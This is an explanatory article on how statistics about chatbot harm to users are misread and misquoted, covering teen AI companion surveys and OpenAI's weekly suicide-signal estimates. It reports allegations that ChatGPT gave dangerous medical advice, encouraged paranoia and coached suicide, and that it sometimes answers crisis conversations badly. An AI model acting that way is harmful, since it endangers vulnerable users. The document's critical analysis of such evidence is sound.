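# How weak or misquoted statistics shape debates about AI harm to users

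## What does a statistic about harm to users measure, and how does it go wrong?

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether chatbots and social media harm the people who use them. Much of the argument rests on a handful of statistics about how many people use these products, how many users are unwell, and how much more often users fall ill than other people. Legislators and courts now act on such numbers. In October 2026 at least eight US states sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), and OpenAI answered partly with usage figures. Two months earlier Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had agreed to an $18 billion settlement of child-safety claims by nearly every state. By August 2026 state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety (Ambrose, 2026, *How Policymakers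 Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*). In April 2026 the US Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*).

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for personal, emotional or role-play conversation, such as Character.AI or Replika. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose chatbots, built for many tasks. Some people use them as companions, and researchers differ on whether to count them as AI companions.

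### Use, distress and cause

Two of the senators who introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 cited nearly the same figure. Josh Hawley, the sponsor, said that more than seventy percent of American children were "now using these AI products". Chris Murphy said that nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship, making them more isolated and disconnected". *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) quotes both. Hawley's sentence is about use, but Murphy's also claims that teenagers use chatbots to replace friends and that this isolates them. A survey that only counts users could not support either addition.

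Researchers can count a product's users with a good survey or the company's own logs. To count how many of those users are in distress, they need a questionnaire, a clinical interview or software that classifies what people type, and these methods can give quite different counts. To learn whether the product causes the distress, they need to know how the same people would have fared without it, which nobody can observe directly. A large answer to one of these questions implies nothing about the others. A high rate of distress among users, for example, doesn't show that the product caused it, just as most people in a hospital are ill but few are ill because they went there.

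Companies, like their critics, can blur the distinction between use and harm. Levy reports that OpenAI told the states that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Iowa had complained of dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia and coaching in suicide, and neither figure measures how often those happen. A teenager who does homework with ChatGPT may also confide in it. The low average is also compatible with heavy use by a few teenagers. If 95 in every 100 spent 10 minutes a day and the other five spent 100, the mean would be 14.5 minutes.

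### Prevalence, base rates and risk

In a hypothetical town with 1,000 teenagers, 300 use a companion app. Researchers interview all 1,000 and find depression in 60 of the users and 70 of the non-users.

Prevalence is the share of a defined group that has a trait or experience in a defined period. The prevalence of depression among the town's users is 20 percent, and it would be higher if the interviewers had asked about depression at any time in the past. The denominator is the group that the percentage is a share of, and changing it changes the percentage. The same 60 depressed teenagers make up 20 percent of the app's users, 6 percent of the town's teenagers and 46 percent of its depressed teenagers.

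A base rate is how common something already is in the comparison population. Here that is 10 percent, the rate among non-users. When a product has many users, the base rate alone can produce a startling count. If one adult in twenty has insomnia, a podcast app with 10 million adult listeners will have about 500,000 listeners with insomnia, even if the app causes none of it.

In the town, 20 percent of users and 10 percent of non-users are depressed, so the users' relative risk is 2 and the absolute difference is 10 more depressed teenagers per hundred. In a second town, where the rates are 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000, the relative risk is also 2, but the absolute difference is one teenager in 10,000. The headline "double the risk" would be accurate for both towns. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, a study with the BBC, argues that readers need the base rate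 to judge whether a risk calls for any action, and suggests that headline writers may like relative risks partly because they sound more dramatic. Health professionals as well as laypeople find a treatment more convincing when they read its benefit as a relative reduction, according to *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, so training seems to offer little protection.

Confusing relative risk with absolute risk can itself do harm. In 1995 British doctors learned from "Dear Doctor" letters, and the public from media reports, that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100 percent. The absolute increase was about one additional woman in 7,000. *Words or numbers* recounts that many women stopped taking the pill, and that many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. Relative figures can also make benefits look larger. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health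 Communication* gives the example of breast screening, which a campaigner can describe as cutting deaths from breast cancer by 25 percent or as saving one woman in 1,000.

Some researchers report an odds ratio instead of a relative risk, and the two are easy to mix up. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the first town the odds of depression are 60 to 240 for users and 70 to 630 for non-users, so the odds ratio is 2.25, while the relative risk is 2. With rates of 60 and 40 percent the odds ratio would also be 2.25, but the relative risk would be only 1.5. A reporter who describes an odds ratio as "times the risk" therefore overstates the difference, especially when the condition is common.

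### Correlation and cause

In the first town, app use and depression are correlated, meaning they occur together more often than they would by chance. The app may cause depression, depressed teenagers may seek out the app, or something else may lead to both, as in the following breakdown, where the researchers also asked each teenager about close friends.

| | Depressed users | Depressed non-users |
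|---|---|---|
| Few close friends | 54 of 180 (30%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| Several close friends | 6 of 120 (5%) | 28 of 560 (5%) |
| All teenagers | 60 of 300 (20%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |

Among teenagers with few friends, app users and non-users are depressed equally often, and the same is true among teenagers with several. Users are depressed twice as often overall only because teenagers with few friends are more likely both to be depressed and to use the app. Researchers can adjust only for things they measured. Adjusting for friendship would also hide a real effect if the app had caused some teenagers to lose friends.

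A randomised trial avoids both problems by assigning people to conditions by chance. If researchers toss a coin for each teenager to decide who gets the app for a month, friendless teenagers will land in both groups in roughly equal proportions, as will teenagers with any trait nobody measured. The researchers can then attribute a later difference in mood to the app. But the trial measures only what one month with this app does to people who agreed to take part, compared with whatever the other group did instead. The result may not hold for a teenager who sought out the app and used it heavily for three years.

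### Effect sizes and pooled studies

Mood has no natural unit, so researchers usually express a difference in mood between two groups as an effect size, d. This is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. *It's the Effect Size, Stupid* (Coe, 2002) gives the example of an experiment in which 38 children heard a story, half in the morning and half in the afternoon, and then answered questions about it. The morning group averaged 15.2 correct answers out of 20 and the afternoon group averaged 17.9. The standard deviation was 3.3, so d was (17.9 − 15.2) / 3.3, or about 0.8.

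To picture a value of d, pick one person at random from each group and ask how often the one from the higher-scoring group has the higher score. With no difference between the groups, the answer is 50 percent. Coe's conversions for three values common in psychology are these:

| Effect size d | Chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the other | Share of the lower group that the average member of the higher group outscores |
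|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 69% |

The statistician Jacob Cohen, whose labels "small" (0.2), "medium" (0.5) and "large" (0.8) most researchers still use, compared 0.2 to the height difference between 15- and 16-year-old American girls. Converting d to a chance uses the formula Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Symptom scores often don't, because most healthy people score near zero and a few score very high. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated such skewed data and found that the converted percentage could be badly off while d itself held up well, so the percentages are best read as approximate.

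A small d can still matter. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* gives the example of an intervention that reliably reduces suicide with a d of only 0.1. Suppose that 5 percent of non-users score above some cut-off for severe distress, and that a product raises every user's score by 0.1 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about 6.1 percent of users would then pass the cut-off, which is 11 more in every 1,000, or about 1.1 million more people if the product has 100 million users. The average would also rise by 0.1 standard deviations if 5 percent of users got worse by two standard deviations and the rest were unaffected. Looking at d alone, a reader can't distinguish these two cases.

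A statistically significant difference can be small. Significance means that a difference of the observed size or more would be unlikely if no true difference existed, and with enough participants almost any difference passes that test. Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, make this point about a very large American study of adolescents, and they urge researchers to define the smallest effect worth caring about and test against that. Small samples, by contrast, give imprecise estimates. For Coe's 38 children, the confidence interval, the range of values for the average effect that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0.14 to 1.46, so the true difference could be barely noticeable or enormous.

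A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies, which narrows the confidence interval around the average effect. The studies still differ in age group, product, duration and country, and real variation in their effects is called heterogeneity. Suppose 30 studies of companion apps and loneliness give an average d of 0.2, with a confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.3. That interval applies only to the average. A prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study is expected to fall, might run from −0.2 to 0.6. The apps in this example raise loneliness on average, but the next app studied could well reduce it. Adding studies keeps narrowing the confidence interval, but does little to narrow the prediction interval once the spread of true effects is known.

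*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to show that a 95 percent prediction interval covers 95 percent of the true effects only on average, over many meta-analyses, and not in each one, as many readers assume. When a meta-analysis has few studies, its interval will probably cover nearly all the true effects, but it may cover far too few. Pooling studies also doesn't remove a bias they share, such as effect-size inflation, the tendency of published effects to be larger than the true ones.

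### How a number changes as people repeat it

People can distort a sound figure after it is published. The sociologist Joel Best calls the result a "mutant statistic", and Case (2001), in *"Mutant Statistics," "Stats Wars," and Other Abuses of Descriptive Statistics*, retells Best's favourite example. An American children's charity wrote in 1994 that the number of children killed each year by guns had doubled since 1950. A journal article misquoted this, claiming that the number had doubled every year since 1950. If one child had died in 1950, that would have meant about a billion deaths in 1980.

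Most alterations are less absurd and so harder to notice. These are the common ones, with made-up cases:

- The definition widens: researchers count teenagers who "often feel sad", and a columnist calls them depressed.
- Somebody swaps the denominator: "20 percent of the app's users are depressed" turns into "20 percent of teenagers are depressed users of the app".
- "Ever" becomes "now": 30 percent of pupils have tried an app at least once, and a campaigner says that 30 percent are on it.
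- Messages become people: a company counts 10,000 messages about loneliness, and a reporter writes of 10,000 lonely users.
- Overlapping groups get added together: 15 percent of users sleep badly and 10 percent are anxious, so a speaker says 25 percent have a problem, though the anxious users may all be among the bad sleepers.
- "Associated with" becomes "causes": users are depressed twice as often as non-users, and a headline writer has the app doubling the risk.
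- A caveat drops out: the researchers recruited 200 volunteers from a support forum, and by the third retelling they are "200 users".

Researchers share the blame with journalists and politicians. Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2018) argue in *Communicating health risks in science publications* that the problem often lies with researchers, and that badly communicated research can do as much damage as badly conducted research.

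The same alterations can make a product look safer than it is. If 1,000 users send 100 messages each, and 500 of the messages express despair, the company can truthfully report that 99.5 percent of messages do not, even though as many as half the users may have written one that does. Similarly, "We found no harm" in a trial of 40 people is easily misquoted as "the app is harmless", although a trial that small would miss most effects of the size in the table above.

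According to Case's summary, Best advises asking how the researchers obtained their data, whether the sample represents the population, what questions they asked and how they interpreted the answers. Sometimes one outside figure is enough to show that a statistic is wrong. Activists and reporters used to repeat that 150,000 American women die of anorexia each year. Anorexia mainly afflicts young women, but only about 55,500 American women and girls aged 15 to 44 died each year of any cause. Death certificates listed anorexia about 70 times a year.

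## Do seven in ten American teenagers use AI companions?

In July 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for young people, published a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, described in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025). In the survey, 72 percent said they had used an AI companion at least once. Hawley's "more than seventy percent", and most later statements like it, probably come from this survey.

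### The sample and the definition

NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, ran the survey between 30 April and 14 May 2025. It drew 719 of the teenagers from its probability panel, which it builds by inviting randomly chosen households to join. The other 341 were volunteers who had signed up with a company called Prodege, so nobody can calculate how likely any given teenager was to be included. NORC weighted both groups to match the US population on age, sex, region, ethnicity and parents' education, and corrected the volunteers' weights further. Robb and Mann give a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, but they caution that statisticians have no agreed way to compute one when a sample includes volunteers. The probability panel also has gaps, since its cumulative response rate was 10.3 percent after refusals and dropouts at each stage.

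The mixed sample may have raised the figure, but it can't account for most of it. Of the 1,060 respondents, 758 had used a companion. Even if all 341 volunteers were among them, the other 417 users would make up 58 percent of the 719 panel members.

The survey's definition of AI companions matters more. Before answering, respondents read a text comparing AI companions to "digital friends or characters" available to talk at any time. Its examples included talking through feelings, role-playing with fictional characters, and chatting about one's day or "anything on your mind". The text named Character.AI and Replika, then added, "It could also include using sites like ChatGPT or Claude as companions". It excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that just answer questions.

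Under this definition, a teenager who had once complained to ChatGPT about a teacher could reasonably answer yes. A teenager who had only asked it for help with an essay should have answered no, but may have skimmed the definition. Robb and Mann list this confusion among the survey's limitations and accept that it may have inflated the usage figures. Michael Robb, the organisation's head of research, told a reporter that the percentage was so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models behind them, such as ChatGPT, though he thought "a lot of kids" were probably using companions even so (Klein, 2025, *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*). Jacqueline Nesi, who studies teenagers and technology, also said the numbers may be slightly too high if teenagers took the questions to cover any chatbot, according to Spark & Stitch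 Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*.

### What the teenagers said they did

The 72 percent counts anyone who had ever tried a companion. The other answers describe how often teenagers used companions and for what.

| Answer | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Have used an AI companion at least once | 72% | All 1,060 |
| Use one a few times a month or more | 52% | All 1,060 |
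| Use one daily | 13% | All 1,060 |
| Use or view them as a tool or program | 46% | All 1,060 |
| Use or view them in any social or personal way | 33% | All 1,060 |
| – for conversation or social practice | 18% | All 1,060 |
| – for emotional or mental health support | 12% | All 1,060 |
| – for role-play | 12% | All 1,060 |
| – as a friend or best friend | 9% | All 1,060 |
| – for romance or flirting | 8% | All 1,060 |
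| Have chosen one over a person for a serious conversation | 33% | 758 users |
| Have felt uncomfortable with something one said or did | 34% | 758 users |
| Spend more time with friends than with companions | 80% | 758 users |

If 72 percent of teenagers had used a companion and only 33 percent reported any social or personal use, then at least 39 percent, more than half of the users, had used one without seeking company, support, role-play or romance. Some of them may have tried Character.AI once out of curiosity, which 28 percent of users gave as a reason, while 30 percent said that companions were entertaining. Others were probably thinking of ChatGPT. Robb and Mann didn't ask which product each teenager had used, so their data can't be used to separate the two groups.

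Partway down the table, the percentages switch from shares of all teenagers to shares of companion users, which makes some answers look more common than they are. A third of users had taken something serious to a companion instead of a person, which is about 24 percent of all teenagers. About half of that group had done so only once or twice.

Robb and Mann themselves err in the reassuring direction when they write that "the majority" view companions as tools. They give the figure as 46 percent, which is less than half of teenagers. It might be a majority of the 72 percent who have used companions, but non-users could also choose that answer. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes the act, goes further by claiming that "most young people use them as a tool" and don't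 confuse companions with a friend. But 9 percent of the teenagers in the 2025 survey, a small minority, said they used or viewed a companion as a friend or best friend.

### How the figures changed in the retelling

Common Sense Media made some of the changes itself. In its press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), its founder, James Steyer, described "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". The report had concluded that most teenagers approach companions pragmatically "rather than as substitutes for human relationships", and only 6 percent of users spent more time with companions than with friends. The organisation was campaigning at the time for a law to ban companions for minors. In a later slide presentation, also titled *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb repeated the survey's definition but left out the sentence about ChatGPT and Claude.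 The next slide lists Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Meta's AI characters as popular platforms, so an audience would naturally take the 72 percent as the share of teenagers who had used products like those.

Axios, in *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), wrote that 72 percent of teenagers "say they use AI for companionship". The 72 percent were teenagers who had tried a type of product called an AI companion, whatever their reason, and only 33 percent had reported any social purpose. Axios added that "more than half of those" did so at least a few times a month. This understates the result, because 52 percent of all teenagers did so, which is 72 percent of users. An earlier version of the article said "every day" instead, which Axios corrected. The daily figure was 13 percent.

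In 2025, Alabama Public Radio carried an NPR report on the survey under a headline that began *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat*. Readers could easily conclude that most teenagers had flirted with an AI, when 8 percent had reported romantic or flirtatious use. The article also attributes the serious conversations to a third of "teens surveyed", but the survey put that question only to users.

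Harrison Dupré's article for the technology site Futurism, *A Staggering Proportion of Teens Say Talking to AI Is Better*, reversed the definition. She wrote that Common Sense Media had defined companions as emotive tools with a persona "as opposed to an assistive, general-use chatbot like ChatGPT". This makes a figure that covers both kinds of product look as if it covers only companions. Axios, by contrast, reported that the survey included ChatGPT and Claude.

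The satisfaction question was misreported most. Robb and Mann asked how conversations with AI companions compare to conversations with real-life friends. Ten percent of respondents found them more satisfying, 21 percent about the same and 67 percent less satisfying. The article at Futurism gives these figures correctly, but its full headline has a "staggering proportion" of teenagers saying that talking to AI is better than talking to real-life friends, when one in ten said so. In Education Week, Klein wrote that about one in three teenagers who use companions found their time with the technology "more satisfying than time with real-life friends", though the headline above her article was correct. Her sentence triples the share who preferred AI and applies it to users instead of all teenagers. Spark & Stitch Institute applied it more narrowly still, to teenagers who had taken serious matters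 to a companion, which shrinks the group to roughly 7 percent of all teenagers.

Even the original 31 percent figure is hard to interpret. All 1,060 respondents got the question, including the 28 percent who had never used a companion, and only 2 percent left it blank. So at least a quarter of the sample compared their friends with something they had never tried. If every non-user answered "less satisfying", the 31 percent all came from the 72 percent who were users, and 43 percent of users found companions at least as satisfying as friends. If the 31 percent included as many non-users as possible, only about 4 percent of users did. The true share is probably well inside that range, but Robb and Mann would need to publish users' answers separately to establish it.

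### The senators' versions

Hawley gave no source in the statement his office published. Harrison Dupré, in *New Law Would Prevent Minors From Using AI Chatbots*, thought he was "seemingly drawing on" Common Sense Media's research, and no other figure on record at the time fits as well. If so, his claim that "more than seventy percent of American children are now using these AI products" changed teenagers to children, "at least once" to "now", and companions to AI chatbots in general. Ages 13 to 17 cover only five of the 18 years of childhood, so 72 percent of that group is about 20 percent of American children, plus however many younger ones use these products.

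Six weeks later Senator Peter Welch, a new cosponsor, said that "nearly three-quarters of all young people" were "now turning to unregulated AI chatbots". Senator Josh Hawley's office published his words in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). "Turning to" suggests that young people go to chatbots out of need, but the figure counts anyone who had ever used one. Murphy's claim that nearly 70 percent were using chatbots as a substitute for friendship is even less accurate. The closest figure in the survey is the 9 percent who used or viewed a companion as a friend. Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, was still quoting Hawley's sentence in May 2026, after the committee vote on the GUARD Act.

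### What newer surveys found

Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025, recruiting them through parents on a panel run by Ipsos. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 percent use AI chatbots, a category in which Pew includes Character.AI as well as ChatGPT and Copilot. About three in ten use them daily. Among all teenagers, 57 percent had used a chatbot to search for information, 54 percent for schoolwork and 47 percent for fun. Sixteen percent had used one for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

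In spring 2025, 72 percent of teenagers told Common Sense Media that they had used an AI companion. Half a year later, 64 percent told Pew that they used any chatbot. Since every companion is a chatbot, the two results are hard to reconcile. The 8-point gap is larger than the combined margin of error of about 5 points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Part of the gap may come from teenagers who had tried a chatbot and stopped, since Common Sense Media counted them and Pew's 64 percent may not include them. The rest probably comes from the sample or from what respondents took "companion" to mean. The comparison makes it hard to believe that 72 percent had used something most people would call a companion.

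Pew's December 2025 report on the same survey, *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, found that 59 percent of teenagers use ChatGPT and 9 percent use Character.AI. The 9 percent figure excludes Replika and smaller apps, and some teenagers, recruited through their parents, may not admit to using a companion. It is still the most direct measure of how many teenagers use a product built for companionship, and it is one eighth of the famous figure. Some reporters described Pew's results carefully. Engadget's headline, *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, accurately states the population, product and frequency.

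Common Sense Media ran two broader surveys of children aged 9 to 17 in 2026. For *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 of them in March. SSRS invited them through parents on its own panel, after testing the questions in interviews with young people (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026). For the other survey, published in October, researchers asked 1,211 young people about their free time and counted "chatbots and companions" together (Common Sense Media, 2026). *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives the results by age.

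| Survey | Ages | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | 13–17 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | 13–17 | Use AI chatbots | 64% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 9–17 | Ever used an AI chatbot | 67% |
| – of whom aged 13–15 | | | 71% |
| – of whom aged 16–17 | | | 77% |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, October 2026 | 9–17 | Ever used a chatbot or companion in free time | 65% |
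| – of whom teenagers | | | 77% |

The March survey also reported a higher headline figure, 86 percent, for the use of any AI. Its definition of AI included the summaries that search engines show above their results, which 75 percent had seen or used, so a child could count as an AI user without ever opening a chatbot. Citing 86 percent as a measure of companion use would repeat the 2025 mistake on a larger scale.

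These newer numbers support Hawley's claim a little better. If he had said that seven in ten American teenagers have tried an AI chatbot, the 2026 surveys would support him. It is still wrong as a claim about all children. If 67 percent of those aged 9 to 17 have used a chatbot, and every year of age has the same number of children, then about 73 percent of children under nine, including babies, would also have to be users to bring the total to 70 percent.

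Estimates of how many teenagers confide in a chatbot depend heavily on the question asked. Pew and the 2025 Common Sense Media survey both put emotional support at 12 percent, and their agreement despite different samples and somewhat different wording makes this one of the more reliable figures here. The Rithm Project's national survey, cited in Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), put "personal and relational support" at 18 percent. But in the March 2026 survey, 37 percent of AI users said they used AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". As a share of everyone in the age group, that is about 35 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 44 percent of 16- to 17-year-olds, around three times Pew's figure.

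Use may have grown between the surveys, but the wording probably explains more of the difference. A teenager who asks ChatGPT how to answer an angry message from a friend is discussing a personal problem, but might not call it emotional support. The March survey also let respondents choose "less than once a month", and that answer accounts for 14 of the 37 points. Only 13 percent of AI users discussed feelings or problems with AI at least weekly. When asked whom they would go to first about such things, 56 percent of all respondents chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot.

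The October survey adds a reason to doubt that most users are attached to these products. Among teenagers who had used AI in their free time, 11 percent enjoyed it "a lot", and the gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey. Supreet Mann, now the organisation's director of research, suggests that young people may treat AI like a search engine or feel ambivalent about it. But people can depend on something they don't enjoy, so the figure doesn't rule out dependence in a minority.

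### Polls on romance with AI

Wording affects the results even more when the subject is romance. In 2025 Vantage Point Counseling Services, a therapy practice in Texas, reported that 28 percent of about 1,000 American adults had had an intimate or romantic relationship with an AI. That same year *Singles in America*, a survey by the dating company Match and the Kinsey Institute, which studies sexuality, found that 16 percent of single adults had engaged with AI as a romantic companion. Single people would presumably do this more than adults in general, many of whom are married, yet the figure for singles is little more than half as large. Differences in wording and samples must explain much of the gap, so neither number is a reliable national rate.

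The claim that one in five students has had a romance with AI comes from *Hand in Hand*, a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington. The report's figure is 19 percent of high-school students, but these students said that they or someone they knew had had such a relationship, so many students could be reporting the same romance. Suppose that 2 percent of students had had one, and that each student knew about the love lives of ten others. If the romances were scattered at random, about 20 percent would truthfully answer yes. The real share could be higher than 2 percent, since teenagers may hide such things from their friends, but it can't be worked out from the 19 percent figure.

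### The strongest statement the data support

About seven in ten American teenagers have used an AI chatbot, and roughly three in ten use one daily. About one in eight say they have used one for emotional support, and around one in ten use Character.AI or describe a chatbot as a friend. Perhaps more than a third have talked to AI about a personal problem. All of these figures come from what teenagers told pollsters, and none measures harm.

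## Do a million people a week plan suicide with ChatGPT?

Common Sense Media had to rely on what teenagers told pollsters. OpenAI holds its users' conversations, so it can look for signs of distress in what they type. The first estimates of how many users show such signs come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a blog post of 27 October. For a typical week, the post gives these shares:

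| Sign | Share of active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | – |
| Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | – | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Reporters calculated the figure of a million people, which does not appear in the post. They multiplied the 800 million weekly users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced earlier that month by 0.15 percent, which gives 1.2 million. The headline of a TechCrunch story, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, attributes the number to the company, although the story shows the multiplication.

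The multiplication is sound if both inputs are, but the result is as vague as the 0.15 percent. "Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" might appear in the chats of a novelist or of a mother worried about her son. The phrase also leaves out people who think about suicide without any plan, and people who only hint at one. So the number of users with suicidal thoughts could be well above 1.2 million, even if the number planning suicide is well below it.

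### What a detector of rare events counts

OpenAI attached several caveats to the figures, which it called an initial analysis that "may change materially" as its definitions, methods and users change. The categories overlap because some users show more than one kind of sign. The conversations are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can change the result a lot. A system also can't catch a useful share of the real cases without some false alarms, much as a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

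Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed exactly how it identifies users in distress. It also hasn't published the detector's error rates, which matter a lot. Here are two invented sets of error rates, applied to 800 million users.

| | Few true cases, some false alarms | Many true cases, half of them missed |
|---|---|---|
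| True cases | 400,000 (0.05%) | 2,400,000 (0.3%) |
| Share of true cases the detector catches | 90% | 50% |
| Share of everyone else it wrongly flags | 0.1% | 0% |
| True cases flagged | 360,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Other users flagged | about 800,000 | 0 |
| All users flagged | about 1,160,000 (0.145%) | 1,200,000 (0.15%) |
| Share of flagged users who are true cases | 31% | 100% |

In the first column, fewer than a third of the flagged users are true cases. In the second, all of them are, but an equal number of true cases go undetected. The true number is six times as high in the second column as in the first, yet the company would publish almost the same percentage.

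If OpenAI knew its error rates, it could correct for them. Let p be the true share of cases, c the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of other users that it wrongly flags. The flagged share s is then pc + (1 − p)f, and solving for p gives

p = (s − f) / (c − f).

In the first column this is (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.05 percent, which matches the true rate. OpenAI may have made this kind of correction, but it doesn't say in its post whether the 0.15 percent is the raw share flagged or an adjusted one.

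To find c and f, clinicians would have to read both flagged and unflagged conversations. About one in 20,000 unflagged users would be a missed case under the assumptions in the first column, and about one in 670 under those in the second. In a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users, clinicians would probably find at most one missed case under the first set of assumptions and around 15 under the second. This would take a lot of reading and raise privacy questions, but it would distinguish the two situations.

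Even a low error rate per message can wrongly flag many users. By OpenAI's count, users send about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 22 each. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user, and the software wrongly flags one message in 15,000. If each mistake fell on a different user, the mistakes alone would flag 0.15 percent of users.

There is also some reason to suspect that the 2025 estimates missed cases. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents received no alerts. OpenAI replied that the links and alerts can take hours to start working and that most of the testing may have ended before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, according to a Reuters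 report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Parental alerts may not use the same software or threshold as the 2025 estimates, so this is weak evidence about the 0.15 percent figure.

### How the figures changed in the retelling

Several outlets added up groups of users that OpenAI had said overlap. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* summed all three shares to "nearly three million people". That total, 0.37 percent of 800 million, is right only if no user belongs to more than one group. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 1.2 million. A month later, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* said the three million showed signs of "serious mental health emergencies", and counted emotional reliance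 on AI as one of these. OpenAI had called this category "potentially heightened" attachment and listed it separately from emergencies.

Landymore wrote in the Futurism article *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering* that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, which is twice the correct product. The extra 1.2 million are almost certainly the emotionally attached users. Landymore cites Wired's calculation, and according to a correction on Wired's article, it first combined the suicide and attachment figures into one number. He seems to have kept the total but left out the second group.

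Other writers altered the definitions. V2 Radio, a British station, reported 1.2 million people whose conversations "indicate they are planning to take their own lives", which drops the words "potential" and "intent". The Australian Psychological Society said 1.2 million users talked about "suicidal ideation", a broader category for which OpenAI gave no share of users. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07 percent, which covers only psychosis and mania.

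The 0.05 percent is a share of messages, so applying it to 800 million users to get 400,000 people is a mistake. Gizmodo applied it to the 18 billion messages, which gives nine million, but then attributed those messages to the 1.2 million people. The message count includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, so many of the messages may come from users outside the 1.2 million.

Reporters also misread a test score. OpenAI tested its new model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 91 percent of the answers met the company's standard. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported this as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9 percent of the time. But the standard covers more than helplines, and the testers had picked conversations likely to draw out bad answers. OpenAI says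 these error rates don't represent ordinary use. UnHerd (2025), a British opinion site, combined the 91 percent with "more than a million" chats a week to infer "a staggering amount of risk". The real failure rate is probably lower than 9 percent, though nobody outside the company knows it. UnHerd's argument would still hold at a lower rate, since mishandling 1 percent of 1.2 million cases would give 12,000 people a bad answer every week.

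By August 2026 the percentage was ten months old and still in use. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR story, multiplied it by 900 million users to get over 1.35 million. The additional 150,000 people come entirely from the growth in users. No newer measurement of the percentage had been published, although OpenAI had changed the model and its safeguards, and the mix of people using it had probably changed too.

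### Comparing the figure with ordinary rates of suicidal thinking

Suicidal thoughts are common enough that any service with 800 million users will have many who experience them. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy organisation, which reports that 12.6 percent of 18- to 25-year-olds in the United States seriously thought about suicide in 2024.

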